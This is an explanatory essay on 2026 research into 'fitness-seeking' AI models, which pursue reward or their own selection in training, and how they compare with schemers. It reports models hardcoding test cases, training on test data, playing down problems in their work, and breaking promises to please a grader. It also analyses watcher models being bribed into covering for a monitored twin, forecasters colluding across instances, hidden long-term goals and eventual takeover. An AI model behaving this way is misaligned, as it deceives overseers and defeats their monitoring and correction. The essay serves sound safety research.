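Between 2019 and 2021, researchers wanted short-sighted models and worried that training would produce far-sighted ones. In 2026, some asked what developers should do if ordinary training unintentionally produced short-sighted models. They meant models that seek a high score on their current task, regardless of the quality of the work.

Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described a family of such models in *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026). "Fitness" has roughly its evolutionary meaning, so a pattern of behaviour is fit if training and the developers' choices tend to keep it. A fitness-seeker wants its behaviour to be kept, or wants something that leads almost directly to this, such as reward.

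Mallen contrasts fitness-seekers with schemers, which are deceptively aligned models. Suppose a model passes every test on a coding task. A schemer passes because it wants to be deployed and eventually fill the world with paperclips. A reward-seeker passes because it wants a high score. A third model might pass because training has given it a collection of useful habits and no overall goal. All three get the same reward, so developers can't use it to tell which model they have.

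Mallen thinks fitness-seekers are plausible because a single goal that works on every task is simple, and training would reinforce it in more situations than any particular habit. Schemers share this advantage, but they also have to work out why they should cooperate with training. Mallen thinks training might remove that extra reasoning if the model never needs it, leaving a model that seeks selection for its own sake.

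### How far ahead they would look

The fitness-seekers he describes have different horizons:

| Type | What it wants | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | The reward for its current episode | To the end of the episode |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | The total later reward that training credits to its current action | To the last reward credited to that action |
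| Deployment influence-seeker | To be the model doing the work after training | Into deployment |

Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode, and training credits it to every action, so the first two types behave alike. MONA can separate them because the overseer rates each step. Mallen suggests that developers could use MONA to favour return-on-the-action seekers, then set the approval to about zero in deployment so that the model again works towards the final reward at every step. He thinks such a model might be safer because it could hardly take over the world with a single action. But he doesn't find this very reassuring, because once any action gained control of the reward, the model could easily reward the other actions that had helped.

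The case for expecting short horizons is that training responds only to what happens fairly soon after an action. Woodruff and Mallen (2026), in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, considered the alternative, a model that wants reward for every copy of itself. Much of the text models learn from refers to all copies of an AI by one name, as though they were one individual, so a model might start out thinking of itself that way.

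If episodes affected each other, training would work against a model caring about all its copies. For example, developers sometimes ask a model, in a separate episode, to confess whether it cheated on a task. A model that cares about all its copies might lie, because an honest answer would lead developers to fix the loophole. The lie would score badly, and training would either make the model more short-sighted or teach it to hide its wider goal. Woodruff and Mallen think current training has little of this pressure but expect more as models increasingly train together.

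One tentative estimate for near-future models that want reward for its own sake gives a 55% chance that they want it only within the episode, a 25% chance that they want it beyond the episode and hide this to protect the goal, and a 20% chance that they want it beyond the episode without hiding it. These figures are judgements, and they still imply a 45% chance that such a model is far-sighted.

### Signs in current models

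In the Redwood Research post *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026), Mallen wrote that models routinely write programs that recognise particular test cases, train on data meant for testing, and play down problems in their work. Mallen called this behaviour "still somewhat incoherent" but thought it increasingly resembled fitness-seeking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that every model tested exploited flaws in its instructions at non-negligible rates in most of eight settings. Such cheating need not be reward-seeking, since a model can also cheat out of habit.

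*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, comes closer to testing the motive. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores answers, rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model is following the grader, the two copies should behave differently.

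They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a separate test with coding styles, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make models give more weight to the grader's preferences, but they don't show how common this is in released models, which have had safety training.

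They also don't show that the models are short-sighted. A schemer would follow the grader too, because it needs the grader's approval to reach deployment. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to the study, says that current models probably seek reward as an end in itself, but that the results fit either explanation. It suggests changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have power over its long-term goals. If the model's behaviour changed, that would be evidence of a far-sighted motive. The paper lists this as an open problem, so the best evidence that models seek reward doesn't measure how far ahead their goals extend.

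### Whether short-sightedness makes them safer

The main argument for safety dates from 2019 and holds that a model with no stake in the future has no reason to hide. Mallen describes an "honest test", in which developers give a model real control over its own training in a sealed environment and tell it truthfully what they are doing. A reward-seeker that cares only about the present should set its reward to the maximum, even if developers would then refuse to deploy it. Unlike the 2021 plan, the test doesn't require anyone to inspect the model's reasoning.

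The model has to believe the offer, however. Suppose it earns 1 by ignoring the offer, earns 10 by accepting a genuine one, and loses 5 by accepting a trap. If it gives probability c to the offer being genuine, accepting is worth 10c − 5(1 − c) on average, which is more than 1 when c is above 40%. If developers respond to a failed test by training the model against what it did, the model may learn to distrust them and then pass the next test while still seeking reward. A model that seeks influence would decline even a genuine offer, since it wants to be deployed.

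Mallen also expects fitness-seekers to be more selfish than schemers. If developers use one copy of a reward-seeker to watch another, the watcher gains nothing by covering for the other and may earn reward by reporting it. Fitness-seekers may also be easy to satisfy, because giving them a high score takes almost no resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026) explores giving models what they want so that they have less reason to cheat. It warns that this might make them try less hard and would stop being enough once they were vastly more powerful than people.

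But if developers can satisfy a model with small rewards, others can too. Suppose the watcher earns 1 for reporting its twin, and the twin promises it a reward of 100 after taking control of the company's computers. The watcher does better by staying silent if it thinks the promise has more than a 1% chance of being kept. If the watcher cares only about reward it receives within a fixed period of calendar time, a payment after that period won't tempt it. But if it cares about reward for its current episode, the promise might still work, because an AI in control could change the reward recorded for that episode long afterwards.

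The other worry is that the short horizon may not last. A model that has always pursued reward may be given work that nobody is scoring, and its goal would then be unclear. If it reasons about what to pursue, any slight interest it has in the long term may come to guide it, because a goal like "get reward now" gives it no reason to preserve that goal. Mallen adds that a single copy could pass a new long-term goal to others through shared notes or memory, so the change might have to happen only once.

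Developers could also cause the change by repeatedly removing models that visibly misbehave, since the ones left may be those that care about staying hidden. Mallen still considers fitness-seekers less dangerous than schemers, but expects that sufficiently capable ones would probably take control, because force would eventually get them what they want more reliably than people would. He describes this analysis as speculative, and nobody has tested the claims about reflection on a model known to be a myopic fitness-seeker.

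### Getting long-range forecasts from a short-sighted model

In the near term, Mallen is most concerned that fitness-seekers will do work that only looks good. They try hard where somebody will check the result, but safety research and long-term strategy are difficult to check. Forecasts are a simple example, since nobody can score one until the event happens.

*Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 Redwood Research post by Arun based mostly on Mallen's ideas, imagines a model called Requiem that has always received its reward soon after answering. Developers could score its one-month forecasts against the facts, but another model judged its longer forecasts on how good they looked. Requiem's one-month forecasts are therefore excellent, but its three-month forecasts are polished but unreliable, though it could do better.

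Arun proposes splitting the long forecast into short ones. In the example, developers want to know in August who will win an election on 7 November. On 7 August, they ask the model to predict the forecast it will give on 7 September. In September, they ask for the forecast it will give on 7 October, and in October they ask who will win. The developers score each forecast against the next, and the last against the election result.

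Some invented probabilities show why this might work. Suppose that by September the news will be good for the candidate with probability 60% and bad with probability 40%:

| News by September | Possible October forecasts | Best September forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 (three times in four) or 0.4 (one in four) | 0.7 |
| Bad | 0.6 (one time in four) or 0.2 (three in four) | 0.3 |

With squared error, the best prediction of an uncertain number is its average. The best August forecast is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, which is also the candidate's true chance of winning. The October model forecasts honestly because the result will arrive within its horizon. The September model does best by predicting that honest forecast, and the August model by predicting September's. If the news is good and the candidate wins, the scores might be:

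| Date | Forecast | What developers compare it with | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0.54 | September's forecast, 0.70 | 0.026 |
| 7 September | 0.70 | October's forecast, 0.80 | 0.010 |
| 7 October | 0.80 | The result, 1 | 0.040 |

The chain depends on the last row, because without it the model could output 0.5 every time and score perfectly. The arrangement also makes the whole chain far-sighted, although no model in it looks more than a month ahead. Yudkowsky had similarly said that a far-sighted planner could have short-sighted parts.

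Errors can build up along the chain. If each forecast adds 0.05 of excess optimism, October's is 0.05 too high on average, September's is 0.10 too high, and August's is 0.15 too high, giving 0.69 instead of 0.54. Training could correct this because each forecast would miss the next by a detectable 0.05. With a logarithmic score, Arun calculates that the bias could grow exponentially.

The scheme closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard family of methods in reinforcement learning. These methods estimate the value V of each situation by moving the estimate towards the one that follows:

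V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and α controls the size of the adjustment. In the election example, s is August, s′ is September, r is 0 because nobody knows the result yet, and γ is 1. With α = 0.1, August's estimate would rise from 0.54 to 0.556.

Temporal-difference learning teaches a system to make better estimates over many attempts, while Arun assumes that the model can already forecast and needs a reason to try. Arun's method might therefore work before any further training, if the model understands the scoring and believes that developers will carry it out. A model that suspects it is being tested would go back to writing whatever looks good.

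### The old objections return

A public forecast can still change what it predicts. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a model whether their rivals will remain cautious for the next six months. The model predicts that they won't, each company decides it can't risk falling behind, and the forecast comes true because the companies believed it. A forecast of continued caution might also have come true, so this is the earlier problem of choosing among fixed points.

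The model might also collude with its later instances. In the example, suppose October's model believes 0.80 but reports 0.75, to be closer to September's forecast. September's error falls from 0.010 to 0.0025, while October's expected error rises only from 0.160 to 0.1625. October's model accepts a slightly larger error to help its predecessor, as agents do with Xu and Hubinger's DEFERENCE button. But it has no successor to do the same for it, so it may have no reason to cooperate, and earlier models that expect this may not cooperate either. Arun is unsure how serious collusion would be. He thinks it would be difficult to influence the world by answering one question repeatedly, but easier if people act on the answers or if the model does other work between forecasts.

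A harder problem is that AIs might come to control the reward. If developers ask whether AIs will seize power, the model may expect those AIs to be giving out the reward when the question resolves, and so say whatever would please them. The same could happen with questions about earlier events, if anthropic uncertainty leads the model to think it may be in a simulation run by such an AI. Arun recommends using the method mainly for questions that will resolve well before any takeover. Stopping just before a takeover wouldn't be enough, because the last model in the chain could still expect the AIs that took over to reward it.

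Arun mentions two remedies from *Conditioning Predictive Models* for self-fulfilling forecasts. One is to ask what would happen in a world without such forecasters, but the August model has to predict a forecast that wouldn't exist in that world. The other is to use a model that follows LCDT and so ignores its influence on other agents' decisions. Arun says that both have problems and would need at least some changes to work here, but he doesn't specify them. An LCDT forecaster would also need reliable tags for voters, companies and its own later instances, which nobody knew how to provide in 2021.

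Arun reports no experiments, so the case for recursive forecasting so far rests only on the argument that a short-sighted model would have the right incentives. A first test could compare the direct and chained three-month forecasts of a model trained to seek short-term reward. Even a good result would not show that the same incentives would work on a commercial model whose horizon nobody has measured.
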